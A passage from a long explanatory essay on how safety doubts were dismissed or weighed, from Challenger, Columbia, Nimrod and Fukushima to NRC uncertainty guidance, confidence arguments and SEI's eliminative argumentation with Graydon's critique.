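Muto's reason concerned credibility and had some basis, because seismologists disagreed about whether an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen off Fukushima. A Tokyo court acquitted him and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019, finding that the government body's assessment wasn't reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant. Japan's Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament, however, had called the accident man-made in 2012.

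The court's finding leaves room for criticism of the decision. Shutting down a power station requires strong evidence, but waterproofing a generator room is much cheaper and requires less evidence. Muto also did not have to choose between accepting and rejecting the estimate. He could have asked for the study and protected the generators while he waited.

### Past survival as evidence of safety

In three of the four cases, people took the lack of an earlier disaster as a sign that the doubt was exaggerated. Shuttles had come back from flights in which the O-rings eroded and from others in which foam hit them. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

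A clean record is some evidence of safety, but often less than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the 25th by a shuttle. If each flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still all succeed about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). The 24 earlier successes therefore almost ruled out a loss rate of one in two, but they couldn't rule out one in ten. They were even weaker evidence about a launch at 26°F, because none of them had tested the rings in such cold and, as Cohen argued, repeating a test doesn't raise a claim's grade.

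Near misses make the error worse. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the shuttle decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot encourages the player to think the next is less risky. A fire on the Nimrod needed both fuel in the compartment and a hot surface to ignite it. Each leak that didn't catch fire met the first condition, yet the aircraft's safe return was treated as evidence that it was safe. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), leaks rose from 0.5 to 3.5 per thousand flying hours between 1980 and 2000, and nobody analysed the trend. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the Columbia board listed "an absence of trend analysis" among the failings common to both shuttle accidents.

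Haddon-Cave's review adds that anyone judging only by past incidents would have thought Challenger safe the day before it was lost, and the Piper Alpha oil platform safe the day before it exploded in 1988. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* relates this to his complaint about "pointless" safety cases, which merely document the past.

### Making the doubter prove the danger

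Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. On the night before the launch, he said, "the roles kind of switched", and the company was trying to prove that the motor would fail. It couldn't, so it withdrew its objection. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

Feynman pointed out that no such proof was possible. Some O-rings had held in similar conditions, so it would have been wrong to claim that they would all fail. Boisjoly agreed, and said he had only feared that the cold would slow the seal enough to take it outside the range in which it was known to work. His doubt was mainly an undercutting one, directed at the step from "the rings held on earlier flights" to "the rings will hold tomorrow", so evidence that the rings had held in warmer weather didn't answer it.

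Columbia's engineers were in a similar position. They wanted images to find out whether the wing was damaged, but managers wanted evidence of damage before requesting them. People who accepted risks did not have to meet the same standard. The Columbia board found in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks "without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools to provide it.

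Managers have to require some support for a doubt, or any engineer could stop any launch. The decision that night was only about the next morning, although Mulloy complained that Thiokol's new limit might keep NASA from launching until April, and a permanent ban below 53°F would have been expensive. Endeavour, the shuttle that replaced Challenger, cost about $1.7 billion. If a short delay cost $1 million, waiting was worthwhile as long as it removed a risk of losing the shuttle greater than 1 in 1,700, even without counting the crew. Boisjoly couldn't have given a probability, but he had a physical explanation and the evidence of a damaged booster, and few people who accepted both could have been sure that the risk was lower than that.

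### Further study, and labels without analysis

TEPCO called for more work on the 15.7-metre estimate rather than rejecting it, and BAE Systems called for more work on H73 rather than declaring it safe. Meanwhile, the reactors kept running and the aircraft kept flying. After foam hit a booster in October 2002, NASA told the fuel tank's managers to find the cause, but the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. In each case, the organisation ran the risk during the study as if it had accepted it, but nobody had to explain why the risk was acceptable.

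Further study is often the right response to an uncertain doubt. It differs from dismissal if somebody has a deadline, the organisation takes precautions in the meantime, and everyone knows what will happen if the study confirms the doubt. TEPCO had no deadline and no temporary protection against a high wave. The chance of such an earthquake off Fukushima was about 0.2% a year on the government body's figures, so waiting nearly three years carried a risk of roughly 0.6%. TEPCO's managers might have accepted that risk if someone had put it to them, but there is no sign that they calculated it.

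A short label can lead readers to assume that more analysis was done than actually was. Someone who read in 2005 that H73 was "Tolerable" would have assumed that an engineer had compared the duct's temperature with the fuel's ignition point and looked up the number of leaks. "Turnaround issue" likewise suggested that somebody had studied what foam could do to a wing. The waivers on the O-rings may have had a similar effect, since each one showed that a manager had considered the problem and let the shuttle fly. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave called this sort of reassurance "paper safety".

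ONR now gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case, and the UK government's manual on safety cases for military aircraft has a chapter on the same pitfalls. However, knowing about these pitfalls may not be enough to avoid them. NASA's investigators had described the organisational causes of both shuttle losses in detail, yet Haddon-Cave noted that the Nimrod accident had similar ones.

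### The dispute over why Challenger flew

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joint was dangerous and failed to tell their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book alongside other accounts.

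Vaughan argued that the managers had followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Each time a ring came back damaged, engineers and managers studied the damage, found what looked like a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. That decision became the baseline for the next, so they came to accept more and more damage as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. The waivers were part of NASA's ordinary procedure, and on the last night managers asked for numbers because that was always the practice in their engineering culture.

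Vaughan's account explains why Thiokol's own engineers were willing to fly with eroded rings throughout 1985, which is hard to explain by blaming a few reckless managers. It fits the night before the launch less well, since Lund testified that he had never before heard such comments from Marshall, and Boisjoly said that the standard was the opposite of the usual one. If she is right even about the earlier years, honest people who analyse every doubt and record their reasons can still accept a fatal risk. Better records alone wouldn't have stopped them. Someone also had to compare the latest damage with the original design, in which the rings weren't supposed to erode at all.

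Writers also disagree about how good the engineers' evidence was. The statistician Edward Tufte argued in 1997 that they could have won the argument with one chart plotting damage against temperature for every flight. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers didn't have all those temperatures that evening, and that Tufte had confused air temperature with ring temperature. This weakens the complaint that the engineers presented their case badly. It also means that the managers rejected the doubt before anyone had put together the best evidence for it.

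### Why accidents can't show how often dismissal goes wrong

Investigators look for the warnings that preceded an accident and have no reason to look for warnings that no accident followed. Suppose four dismissed doubts have led to disaster. If the organisations dismissed 400 doubts in all, they were wrong once in a hundred times, and if they dismissed 400,000, once in a hundred thousand. The accident reports could be the same in both cases. Estimating how often such dismissals are wrong would require a sample of doubts chosen without regard to outcome, or studies of how well experts judge doubts.

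Most people have forgotten that Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad before the Challenger launch. The Commission found that the people who approved the launch didn't clearly understand this concern either. The ice played no part in the accident. That doesn't prove NASA was right to launch in spite of it, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck, but if the O-rings had held, both objections would now look like excessive caution. Similarly, foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six flights before Columbia's last, and each time the people who weren't worried appeared to be right.

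Hindsight also makes the correct warning look clearer than it was. TEPCO's 15.7-metre figure was close to the height of the actual wave, but the engineers had modelled a much smaller earthquake, with the highest water at the southern end of the site. The real tsunami came from the east and flooded the whole front of the plant. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state wasn't liable for failing to order a sea wall, because a wall designed from the estimate would probably not have kept the water out.

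Experience at another plant down the coast suggests that acting on uncertain estimates can still be worthwhile. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami assessment in 2007, the operator of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear power station raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through an unfinished part of the works and disabled one pump, but the others kept running and the reactor cooled down safely.

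## Written criteria in nuclear risk analysis and software safety, 2009 to 2011

Readers of the Nimrod safety case couldn't tell what test a hazard marked "Tolerable" had passed. Two documents published between 2009 and 2011 spelled out such tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote one for calculations of reactor accident risk, and four researchers in Britain and the United States wrote the other for safety cases in general.

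### When an uncertainty is "key" to a decision

Owners of American nuclear plants estimate their risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and work out which equipment failures and human errors would then lead to reactor core damage. They combine the probabilities into a core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year. An owner who wants to change, for example, how long a backup diesel generator may be out of service can use the PRA to argue that the added risk is acceptable.

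Where experts disagree about how to model something, analysts have to make an assumption. For example, how long a plant's batteries last in a power cut depends on how quickly operators switch off unneeded equipment, and there may be no data on that. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) contains many such assumptions, and anyone can doubt them. In March 2009, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1855, which gives guidance on which assumptions need attention. The latest version NRC listed in August 2026 was a revision by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

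The owner first drops any uncertainty that affects only parts of the PRA that the decision doesn't use. If the decision is about the diesel generator, the relevant accidents are those that begin with a loss of outside power. But if the decision also depends on the plant's total core damage frequency, the owner keeps the uncertainties in the whole PRA. Next, the owner drops uncertainties for which the PRA uses a widely accepted model. A remaining uncertainty is *key* if it could push the calculated risk up to or past the limit for the decision. If the risk is already at or over the limit, every relevant uncertainty that would push it higher is key.

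NRC's 2007 definition was broader and also called an uncertainty key if it affected the plant's "risk profile", which includes the list of accidents that contribute most to the risk. Under the current definition, an uncertainty can make a large difference to the risk without being key. For example, if a plant's calculated frequency is 1 in a million per year and the limit is 50 in a million, a mistaken assumption would not be key even if correcting it raised the frequency to 40 in a million, because that is still under the limit.

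This makes sense if the only question is whether to allow a change. A 2008 companion guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) gives the purpose as reasonable assurance that uncertainty doesn't unduly influence the decision. An owner deciding which doubts to investigate to make the plant safer would need a different test.

### The procedure on a small example

In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a plant's core damage frequency is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about once in 33,000 years. The highest acceptable frequency for the decision is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. The risk can therefore rise by a factor of

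5.0 ÷ 3.0 ≈ 1.7

before it reaches the limit.

The analyst takes an event that depends on the doubtful assumption, such as a valve failing to open, and recalculates the risk as if the event were certain to happen. The factor by which the frequency rises is called the event's risk achievement worth. If it is 1.4 for the valve, the frequency rises only to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The frequency stays within the limit even if the valve is certain to fail, so the analyst can set the doubt aside without estimating how likely it is to be true. This is the procedure's main strength, because that likelihood is often the hardest thing to estimate.

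Suppose instead that the factor is 3, so that certain failure would mean a frequency of 9.0 × 10⁻⁵. The doubt is now potentially key, and the analyst works out what chance of valve failure would bring the plant to the limit. If the valve's chance of failing is 1% in the PRA, raising it to 100% adds 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to the frequency. The margin is a third of that, so the plant reaches the limit when the chance of failure is about 34%.

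The analyst then asks whether any credible model gives a figure that high. The uncertainty isn't key if the rival models give figures between 0.5% and 5%, but it is if one of them gives 50%. The owner then has to address it, for example by refining the analysis, changing the request or adding precautions.

### Doubts that matter only in combination

Testing doubts one at a time can miss a serious danger. Suppose a fault at the same plant happens once in 1,000 years and damages the core only if two backup pumps both fail. Each pump has a 1% chance of failing, so this accident adds 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage. If one pump were certain to fail, the plant's total would rise to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, still under the limit, so an analyst who checked each pump separately would drop the doubts about both. But if both were certain to fail, the total would be about 10⁻³, twenty times the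 limit.

Drouin and colleagues therefore require analysts to group events that depend on the same assumption and treat them all as certain failures together. Analysts must also group different assumptions that affect the same function. For example, a plant that has lost power can recover it by restoring the outside supply or by repairing a diesel generator, so being too optimistic about both is worse than being too optimistic about one. Grouping largely solves the problem of many small doubts that each fall below a threshold, provided that the analyst judges correctly which ones belong together.

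Thresholds can also give wrong results because of a calculation error. PRA software usually discards combinations of failures whose frequency is below a cut-off. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves of the same type, each with an average failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³. Multiplying the averages gives about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ as the probability that both fail. But nobody knows the true failure rate for this type of valve, and if it is higher than expected, it is higher for both valves. Allowing for this raises the average probability that both fail to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as high.

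If an accident that needed both valves began once in 2,500 years and the cut-off was 10⁻⁹ per year, the first figure would put the combination just below the cut-off and the second well above it. One such mistake hardly matters, but a PRA can contain an enormous number of combinations.

### Credible alternatives and minority views

In 2009 the NRC told analysts to look for "reasonable" alternative assumptions, and in 2017 it changed the word to "credible". Drouin and colleagues define a credible assumption as one that has a sound technical basis and was submitted by relevant experts, meaning people with explicit knowledge and experience of the issue. The definition doesn't require most experts to agree, so a few specialists with a good argument should be enough.

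An analyst can look at how other plants' assessments handled the same issue to find alternatives, or can vary a number. For example, if the PRA assumes that operators will switch off unneeded equipment in time, the analyst can halve the battery life to see the effect of their failing to do so under stress. Analysts commonly multiply a figure by 2, 5 or 10, but they have to justify the factor they choose.

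Majority opinion has more influence through the rule on *consensus models*. A consensus model has a published basis, has passed peer review, and has been widely adopted by "an appropriate stakeholder group". Long-established practices can also qualify. An analyst who uses a consensus model doesn't have to consider alternatives.

A correct minority view can therefore go untested. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that the standard model of leaks from a coolant pump's seals is too optimistic. The engineer's alternative may be credible by the NRC's definition, but a plant that uses the standard model can ignore it. Similarly, TEPCO's managers kept using their older method for calculating tsunamis while an engineering society considered the higher estimate.

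The definition of a credible assumption also fits some doubts poorly. If someone points out that nobody has tested the seals at a certain temperature, they have raised an undercutting doubt but have no rival model to submit. And when a problem is new, there may be nobody with experience of it.

The guidance limits the consensus rule in several ways. NRC must have used or accepted the model for the kind of decision in question, because a model can be good enough for one purpose but not another. If two supposed consensus models give different results, neither qualifies. Analysts must still allow for uncertainty in the model's input values. There was no agreed list of consensus models in 2017. EPRI had compiled a list of candidates, but NRC had not reviewed it.

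NRC's staff also check how the owner sorted the uncertainties. They start from all those the owner identified, including any judged not to be key, and they can reject the request. But they generally don't audit the PRA if the calculated risk is at least ten times below the limit. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) adds that plants which follow its guide don't need an in-depth review of their basic PRA, so that reviewers can concentrate on key assumptions and areas that peer reviewers have identified. An owner who wrongly leaves out a serious doubt may therefore get both a lower risk figure and a less thorough check.

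Some protections work even when the sorting is wrong. The NRC expects plants to keep safety margins and several layers of defence, which may help against dangers that nobody has thought of. It also expects owners to monitor the effects of a change. Core damage expected once in 33,000 years is too rare to check by observation, but owners can count how often a valve sticks and find out that an assumption about it was wrong. Designers of plants that don't exist yet must record the assumptions they make in place of data and check them when the information becomes available.

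### A separate argument about confidence

NRC's procedure depends on a numerical model and a limit to compare it with, and many safety cases have neither. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) offers a method that uses words instead. Hawkins and colleagues argue that writers of safety cases mix up the explanation of how the system controls each hazard with the explanation of why anyone should trust the evidence. Writers then include anything with "any possible bearing" on safety, which produces a rambling document whose weak points are hard to see. Hawkins and colleagues note that Haddon-Cave had found many of the same problems.

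They therefore split the case into two arguments. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons to accept each step of reasoning, piece of evidence and piece of background information in the safety argument. Its writers must persuade a sceptical audience that there are good grounds for accepting each of these, that they have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are too small to worry about.

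Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps assurance deficits, a term Graydon treats as another name for defeaters. In practice, a deficit is usually an undermining or undercutting doubt, because it is a lack of evidence rather than a sign of danger.

Filling a gap in a safety argument can strengthen or weaken the argument. Suppose the argument claims that a piece of software will always return a value, but nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops. The analysis might support the claim, or it might reveal a loop that refutes the claim. Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking how likely the missing analysis is to reveal a loop. The team can also use this question to decide where to look for evidence against its own case.

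A team can deal with a deficit by changing the design, restricting how people use the system, adding an independent source of evidence, or improving the evidence it has. To accept a deficit that remains, the team can make two claims:

- **Counter-evidence is unlikely.** If the team filled the gap, it probably wouldn't find significant evidence against the claim.
- **The safety argument isn't sensitive to the gap.** Other arguments and evidence would still support the case if the doubt turned out to be true.

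The paper is inconsistent about whether a team must show both that a doubt is probably false and that the case does not depend heavily on the point in doubt. The text requires both for every deficit, but the accompanying diagram requires "at least 1-of-2". If one is enough, a team can accept a doubt that would destroy the whole case because it thinks the doubt is probably false. If both are necessary, a team can never accept a doubt about anything the case depends on heavily, however far-fetched the doubt is.

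Elsewhere the paper suggests, as a compromise, that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk. Experts judge this risk from how likely the claim is to be false and how much damage that would do to the safety argument. The paper mentions the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, but gives no scale for deciding when a deficit is tolerable.

### The insulin pump

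Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers hazards such as dangerously low blood sugar and electric shock. It relies on a document that describes the pump's design, so the confidence argument has to show that readers can trust this document.

One doubt is that the word processor corrupted the document. On counter-evidence, the team replies that nobody has reported such faults in the program. On sensitivity, it replies that engineers also test and analyse the finished pump, so they would notice if it didn't match its description.

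Another doubt is that patients may have altered their pumps, in which case the document no longer describes the pumps in use. The team replies that these patients are generally responsible and that there are no reports of tampering. It adds that the pump checks itself and would very probably detect an alteration and sound an alarm.

In both cases the sensitivity reply is stronger, because it describes something that would catch the problem if it happened. But the reply has to be independent of the original doubt. Suppose the word processor lost the paragraph about what the pump does when its battery is low. Testers who wrote their plan from the same document might never try the pump with a low battery, and so miss the loss. Hawkins and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that the confidence argument as a whole should examine whether separate lines of argument share a weakness.

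The paper also mentions that the safety team might have used the wrong version of the document, but doesn't develop a reply. The team might use document-control records to argue that a mix-up is unlikely, and tests of the finished pump to argue that one would be discovered.

### The two schemes compared

Both schemes apply the tests of relevance, credibility and consequence, although neither uses all three names.

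| Test | Drouin and colleagues | Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the uncertainty affect a part of the PRA that the decision uses? | Does the deficit concern a particular step, piece of evidence or background fact in the safety argument? |
| Credibility | Have relevant experts proposed the alternative, and does it have a sound technical basis? | Is significant counter-evidence likely to exist? |
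| Consequence | Could it push the risk up to or past the limit? | Would the safety argument fail without this point? |

Neither scheme measures consequence directly as harm to people. The NRC's test comes closer, because damage to a reactor core can lead to such harm. A team that ranked doubts only by how much they weaken the argument might put a doubt about a minor skin reaction ahead of one about a fatal overdose. Hawkins and colleagues partly avoid this by telling teams that can't cover everything to start with the claims that matter most for reducing risk.

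The schemes also differ in how much the doubter has to prove. An analyst using NRC's first check assumes the worst and has to show that the plant would still meet the limit. Whether anyone has a credible alternative matters only if the analyst cannot show this. In the confidence argument, the writers have to persuade a sceptic from the start, but an opinion that unfavourable evidence is unlikely may be enough.

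### When nobody has looked for counter-evidence

"There are no reports of tampering" is good evidence only if tampering would probably have led to a report. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 alters the pump and that the manufacturer hears about a tenth of these cases. With 500 patients, it should expect 0.05 reports and has a 95% chance of receiving none. With 50,000 patients, it should expect five reports, and the chance of receiving none is below 1%. A reader of a confidence argument therefore needs to know the number of patients and how reports reach the manufacturer to tell whether the statement is almost worthless or quite convincing.

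Sometimes counter-evidence exists but the team hasn't checked for it. The Nimrod team rated fuel leaks as improbable while the RAF's maintenance records showed dozens a year. Defending that rating in a confidence argument would have required the team to write down its reason, and a reviewer could then have asked whether anyone had read the records. But the method doesn't require the team to say where it searched or what it would have expected to find. Claims that counter-evidence is unlikely would be much easier to check if they included both.

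Hawkins and colleagues offer some protection by asking the team to justify its claim to have found the deficits and its reasons for accepting them. Each reason also appears beside the point it supports, where a reviewer can find it. However, they admit that a large safety case may have too many points for the team to write a confidence argument for each. Goodenough and colleagues, who reviewed the method the following year, also note that teams would have to choose which points to cover by likely risk. A doubt about a point the team leaves out may then get no written answer.

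The evidence that the method works is limited. Hawkins and colleagues report that, in their preliminary experience, it produced clearer and shorter safety arguments, but they don't test whether it helps teams make better decisions about which doubts to accept. A clear argument could still contain a wrong judgement about what is unlikely.

Hawkins, the lead author, later put more weight on how teams work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins proposes a process in which teams look for ways the system may *not* be safe, and expects this to help more than new notations or tools.

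## Eliminative argumentation and the doubts it leaves out, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University developed eliminative argumentation. The method consists almost entirely of looking for ways a system may not be safe, which Hawkins later called on teams to do. The software company BlackBerry QNX used eliminative argumentation for the 2018 certification of its operating system.

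In eliminative argumentation, people become more confident in a claim only by identifying reasons to doubt it and showing that those reasons are false. A successful test adds no confidence until someone identifies which doubt it removes. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues call a test that removes no doubt irrelevant. The result therefore depends heavily on which doubts the team lists. Goodenough and colleagues give several grounds for leaving a doubt off the list or closing it without an answer, but explain them much less carefully than the rest of the method.

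### The keypad argument step by step

The main example in the 2013 paper is the medical keypad. Goodenough and colleagues start with the claim that the manufacturer has dealt with any entry errors the keypad's design could cause, and ask what would make it false. They suggest three design faults: a user might press two keys at once, different users might read the same marking differently, or one press might register twice (key bounce). Each fault is a rebutting doubt and determines what the team has to show next. To answer the doubt about markings, for example, the team must show that the markings are unambiguous.

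The step from these faults back to the main claim relies on an implicit rule that if the team has dealt with every design fault it identified, it has dealt with entry errors. The authors write out this rule and attach an undercutting doubt to it, that the team may have missed a fault. No evidence could remove this doubt completely. In 2012 they had compared the search for doubts to hazard analysis, which is unlikely to find every hazard, and said that the best anyone can do is identify as many as is "reasonable and practicable".

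They then ask the same questions about the claim that the markings are unambiguous. Experts might find an ambiguous marking when they review the design, or users might make mistakes because of one. The team's evidence against these possibilities is a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. The ordinary safety case that the authors use for comparison ends with this evidence. Eliminative argumentation also requires them to consider how the evidence could be wrong, or correct but insufficient, which produces six more doubts.

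| Doubt | What it attacks | Answer in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old design | The review | None written | Eliminated |
| The review process was deficient | The step from the review to the claim | The review followed accepted practice | Eliminated |
| The logs are inaccurate | The logs | None written | Eliminated |
| There were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity | The step from the logs to the claim | None written | Eliminated |
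| The users were atypical | The step from the logs to the claim | None written | Open |
| The conditions of use were atypical | The step from the logs to the claim | None written | Open |

The argument about markings now contains eight doubts, but the authors count only the six in the table. The other two were the general doubts that experts would find an ambiguity and that users would find one, and the six specific doubts replace them. For example, if the experts reviewed the current design and did so properly, their finding removes the general doubt about what experts would find.

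The authors consider four of the six doubts eliminated, so the claim has the grade 4|6. Like Cohen's grades, this isn't a fraction.

Three of the four eliminated doubts have no written answer. The example is imaginary and fills only part of a four-page paper, so the authors may have left the answers out to save space. But the method also allows real teams to end a branch of the argument with a shaded circle when they think the point is obvious, and the doubt then counts as much towards the grade as if they had produced evidence.

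### The grade compared with a probability

Goodenough and colleagues say that confidence in their sense has "little or nothing to do with" the probability that a claim is true. In their 2012 report, they explain why with a small program made of four blocks of code. The program runs block 1, then either block 2 or block 3, then block 4. The claim about this program is that no block contains an error that makes the program fail every time that block runs.

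Suppose each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such an error. Before anyone runs the program, the probability that it has none is 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996. One successful run through blocks 1, 2 and 4 clears those blocks and raises the probability to 0.999, which looks like little progress. The same run raises the grade from 0|4 to 3|4. The authors prefer the grade because it shows what the test accomplished and doesn't depend on an assumed error rate that may be wrong for this program.

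However, the probability is more useful for deciding whether to bother with block 3. The grade shows that one doubt remains, but not whether the chance of an error there is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3. The authors would still use probabilities, but they would put them in the claim itself, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and then list reasons to doubt that claim.

In another of their examples, a team removes a doubt about reliability by passing 15,000 tests. Oddly, passing 30,000 would leave the grade unchanged, because the doubt is already gone. The extra tests support a lower failure rate, but the team would have to make a new, stronger claim to get credit for them.

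### Where a doubt can drop out

In a 2013 workshop paper that Graydon quotes, SEI researchers compare doubts to hazards. They argue that developers don't fill a safety case with "extremely unlikely and minimally impactful" hazards to make it look thorough, so they wouldn't list low-impact doubts and then take credit for eliminating them.

The concern about padding is justified. A team that has eliminated four of six doubts, for a grade of 4|6, could add ten trivial ones, answer them all in an afternoon, and report 14|16. But the rule for omitting doubts mentions only low impact, whereas the hazards used as a comparison are both unlikely and minor. This leaves unclear whether a team may omit a doubt that is very unlikely but would be disastrous if true, such as a conspiracy among nurses to hide their errors. The rule is also broader than it needs to be to prevent padding, because it lets a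 team omit doubts it hasn't answered. A narrower rule would deny credit for eliminating trivial doubts but still require the team to list any that remained open.

After listing a doubt, the writers of a safety argument have to decide when to stop questioning the answer to it. The 2013 keypad paper describes the stopping point in more than one way. In one place, refinement continues until there is "no further useful insight to be gained". In another, it stops when no further doubts are credible, which the paper equates with the point where further work would not increase confidence.

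The tests of useful insight and credibility can lead to different decisions. Suppose the keypad trial is over and nobody recorded who took part. The doubt that the users were atypical is still credible, but the team can't learn anything more by thinking about it. The team could therefore stop there under the test of useful insight, but not under the test of credibility.

The 2015 report moved closer to the test of usefulness. According to Graydon, it has two symbols for ending a branch. Applied to a rule of reasoning, "OK" means that the rule is true by definition. In the four-block program, for example, if every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an error that makes it fail every time. "Assumed OK" means that the writers have reached a point where "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". Two symbols are better than a single shaded circle because a reviewer can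 see what the writers have proved and what they have assumed, and can challenge the assumptions. However, a new doubt may seem unproductive because the matter is settled or because the team has run out of ideas, data or money, and "Assumed OK" does not distinguish between these reasons.

A team can also leave a doubt open and decide that it doesn't deserve more work. Goodenough and colleagues expect this, and say that a list of remaining doubts helps people decide which are "important enough to deserve additional effort". They don't define importance or say who should judge it. But the doubt stays on the record, so someone else can disagree with the team's decision.

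Finally, the team can change the claim. For the system that sometimes fails in the cold, the 2012 report offers only two choices, a repair or a narrower claim. A claim that excludes freezing temperatures should raise new doubts. Users may not read the temperature warning, or may not know how cold the equipment has become in an unheated vehicle. If the team adds these doubts, the argument still covers the danger. If it doesn't, the argument omits a failure that the team observed.

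*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) adds to these choices. A team may show that the unfavourable evidence is itself mistaken, for example because the reported error wasn't an error. It may also accept the evidence and live with less confidence, either by adding a new doubt or by reopening an old one, which Goodenough calls "uneliminating" it. Reopening a doubt matters if the team closed it based on an assumption, but it works only for doubts that somebody wrote down.

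### The same evidence with different grades

The keypad's two open doubts, about atypical users and atypical conditions, show how much these choices affect the record. The table gives the grade that would follow from each.

| What the team does about the two doubts | Eliminated | Listed | What a later reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them open, as the authors do | 4 | 6 | Two unanswered doubts |
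| Omits them as low-impact | 4 | 4 | No sign of either doubt |
| Marks them "assumed OK" | 6 | 6 | Two doubts closed by assumption |
| Limits the claim to users and conditions like those in the trial | 4 | 4 | A narrower claim |
| Runs a new trial with typical users and conditions, and finds no errors | 6 | 6 | Two doubts and the evidence against them |

Only the new trial produces evidence, yet it gives the same grade as marking the doubts "assumed OK". The grades 4|4 and 6|6 both mean that no identified doubt remains, which the authors call total confidence. A hospital that compared two suppliers by their grades would prefer one that omitted the doubts (4|4) to one that honestly left them open (4|6).

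The "assumed OK" row follows the convention of the 2013 paper, in which a doubt counts as eliminated once the writers close its branch with a shaded circle. Graydon's summary of the 2015 report describes eliminated doubts as those marked "OK", which could exclude the ones the writers merely assumed away. On that stricter reading, the two doubts would still count as open. The other four would have to as well, because nobody has proved by logic that the logs are accurate or that the experts reviewed the current design, so the grade for the original example would be 0|6. A strict rule would therefore make it almost impossible to eliminate doubts about the physical world, while a lenient one lets assumptions raise the grade.

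Goodenough and colleagues leave both doubts open and say that someone needs to deal with them, so they do not misuse these options themselves. They also assume, as Graydon notes, that developers won't deliberately choose their doubts to give a misleading impression. That assumption is hard to rely on when a manufacturer wants to sell the device. Even an honest manufacturer might think its trial users were typical enough, and would have no written test to show it was wrong.

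### Graydon's two doubts about a software test

Patrick Graydon, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, criticised the count in 2016. In his example, developers use test results to support a claim that some software meets a safety requirement. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version. Another is that random bit flips, which change a 0 in a computer's memory to a 1 or the reverse, corrupted the test report while someone was writing it.

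A team that rules out only the bit flips and a team that rules out only the wrong version both get the grade 1|2. The first team still doesn't know whether its tests apply to the product, while the second has only a remote possibility left to rule out. Anyone who compares the two grades will conclude that the arguments are equally strong.

The SEI authors knew that doubts differ in importance. Graydon quotes them asking whether removing the more important of two doubts should give more confidence than removing the other, even though the grade is 1|2 either way. They answered that weighting the doubts wasn't essential, because a developer wouldn't list low-impact ones. In Graydon's example, the developer would leave out the bit flips. The grade would then sensibly be 0|1 until the team checked the software version and 1|1 afterwards.

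However, the method doesn't tell the team how to decide that the bit flips have a low impact. In one sense their impact is high, because a flip that turned "fail" into "pass" would make the report as misleading as one about the wrong software. The two doubts differ mainly in how likely they are to be true. So the team needs to estimate probability to decide what goes on the list, although the authors say that confidence in their sense has little to do with probability. Neither the omitted doubt nor the estimate used to omit it affects anything that a reader sees.

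Bit flips are an easy case because almost everyone would dismiss them, but many real doubts are harder to judge. Suppose the engineers tested the software on a desktop simulator, and someone doubts that it behaves the same way on the device's own processor. An engineer who has seen timing faults only on the real processor would list this doubt, but a colleague who has used the simulator for years without trouble might not. Both could follow the method faithfully and report different grades.

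Graydon reproduces an example from the 2015 SEI report that shows how unequal two listed doubts can be. The claim is that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, with 99% statistical certainty. To support this, the system must pass 4,603 randomly chosen tests without a failure, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01. The report splits this requirement into two doubts, one about the first 4,100 tests and one about the remaining 503.

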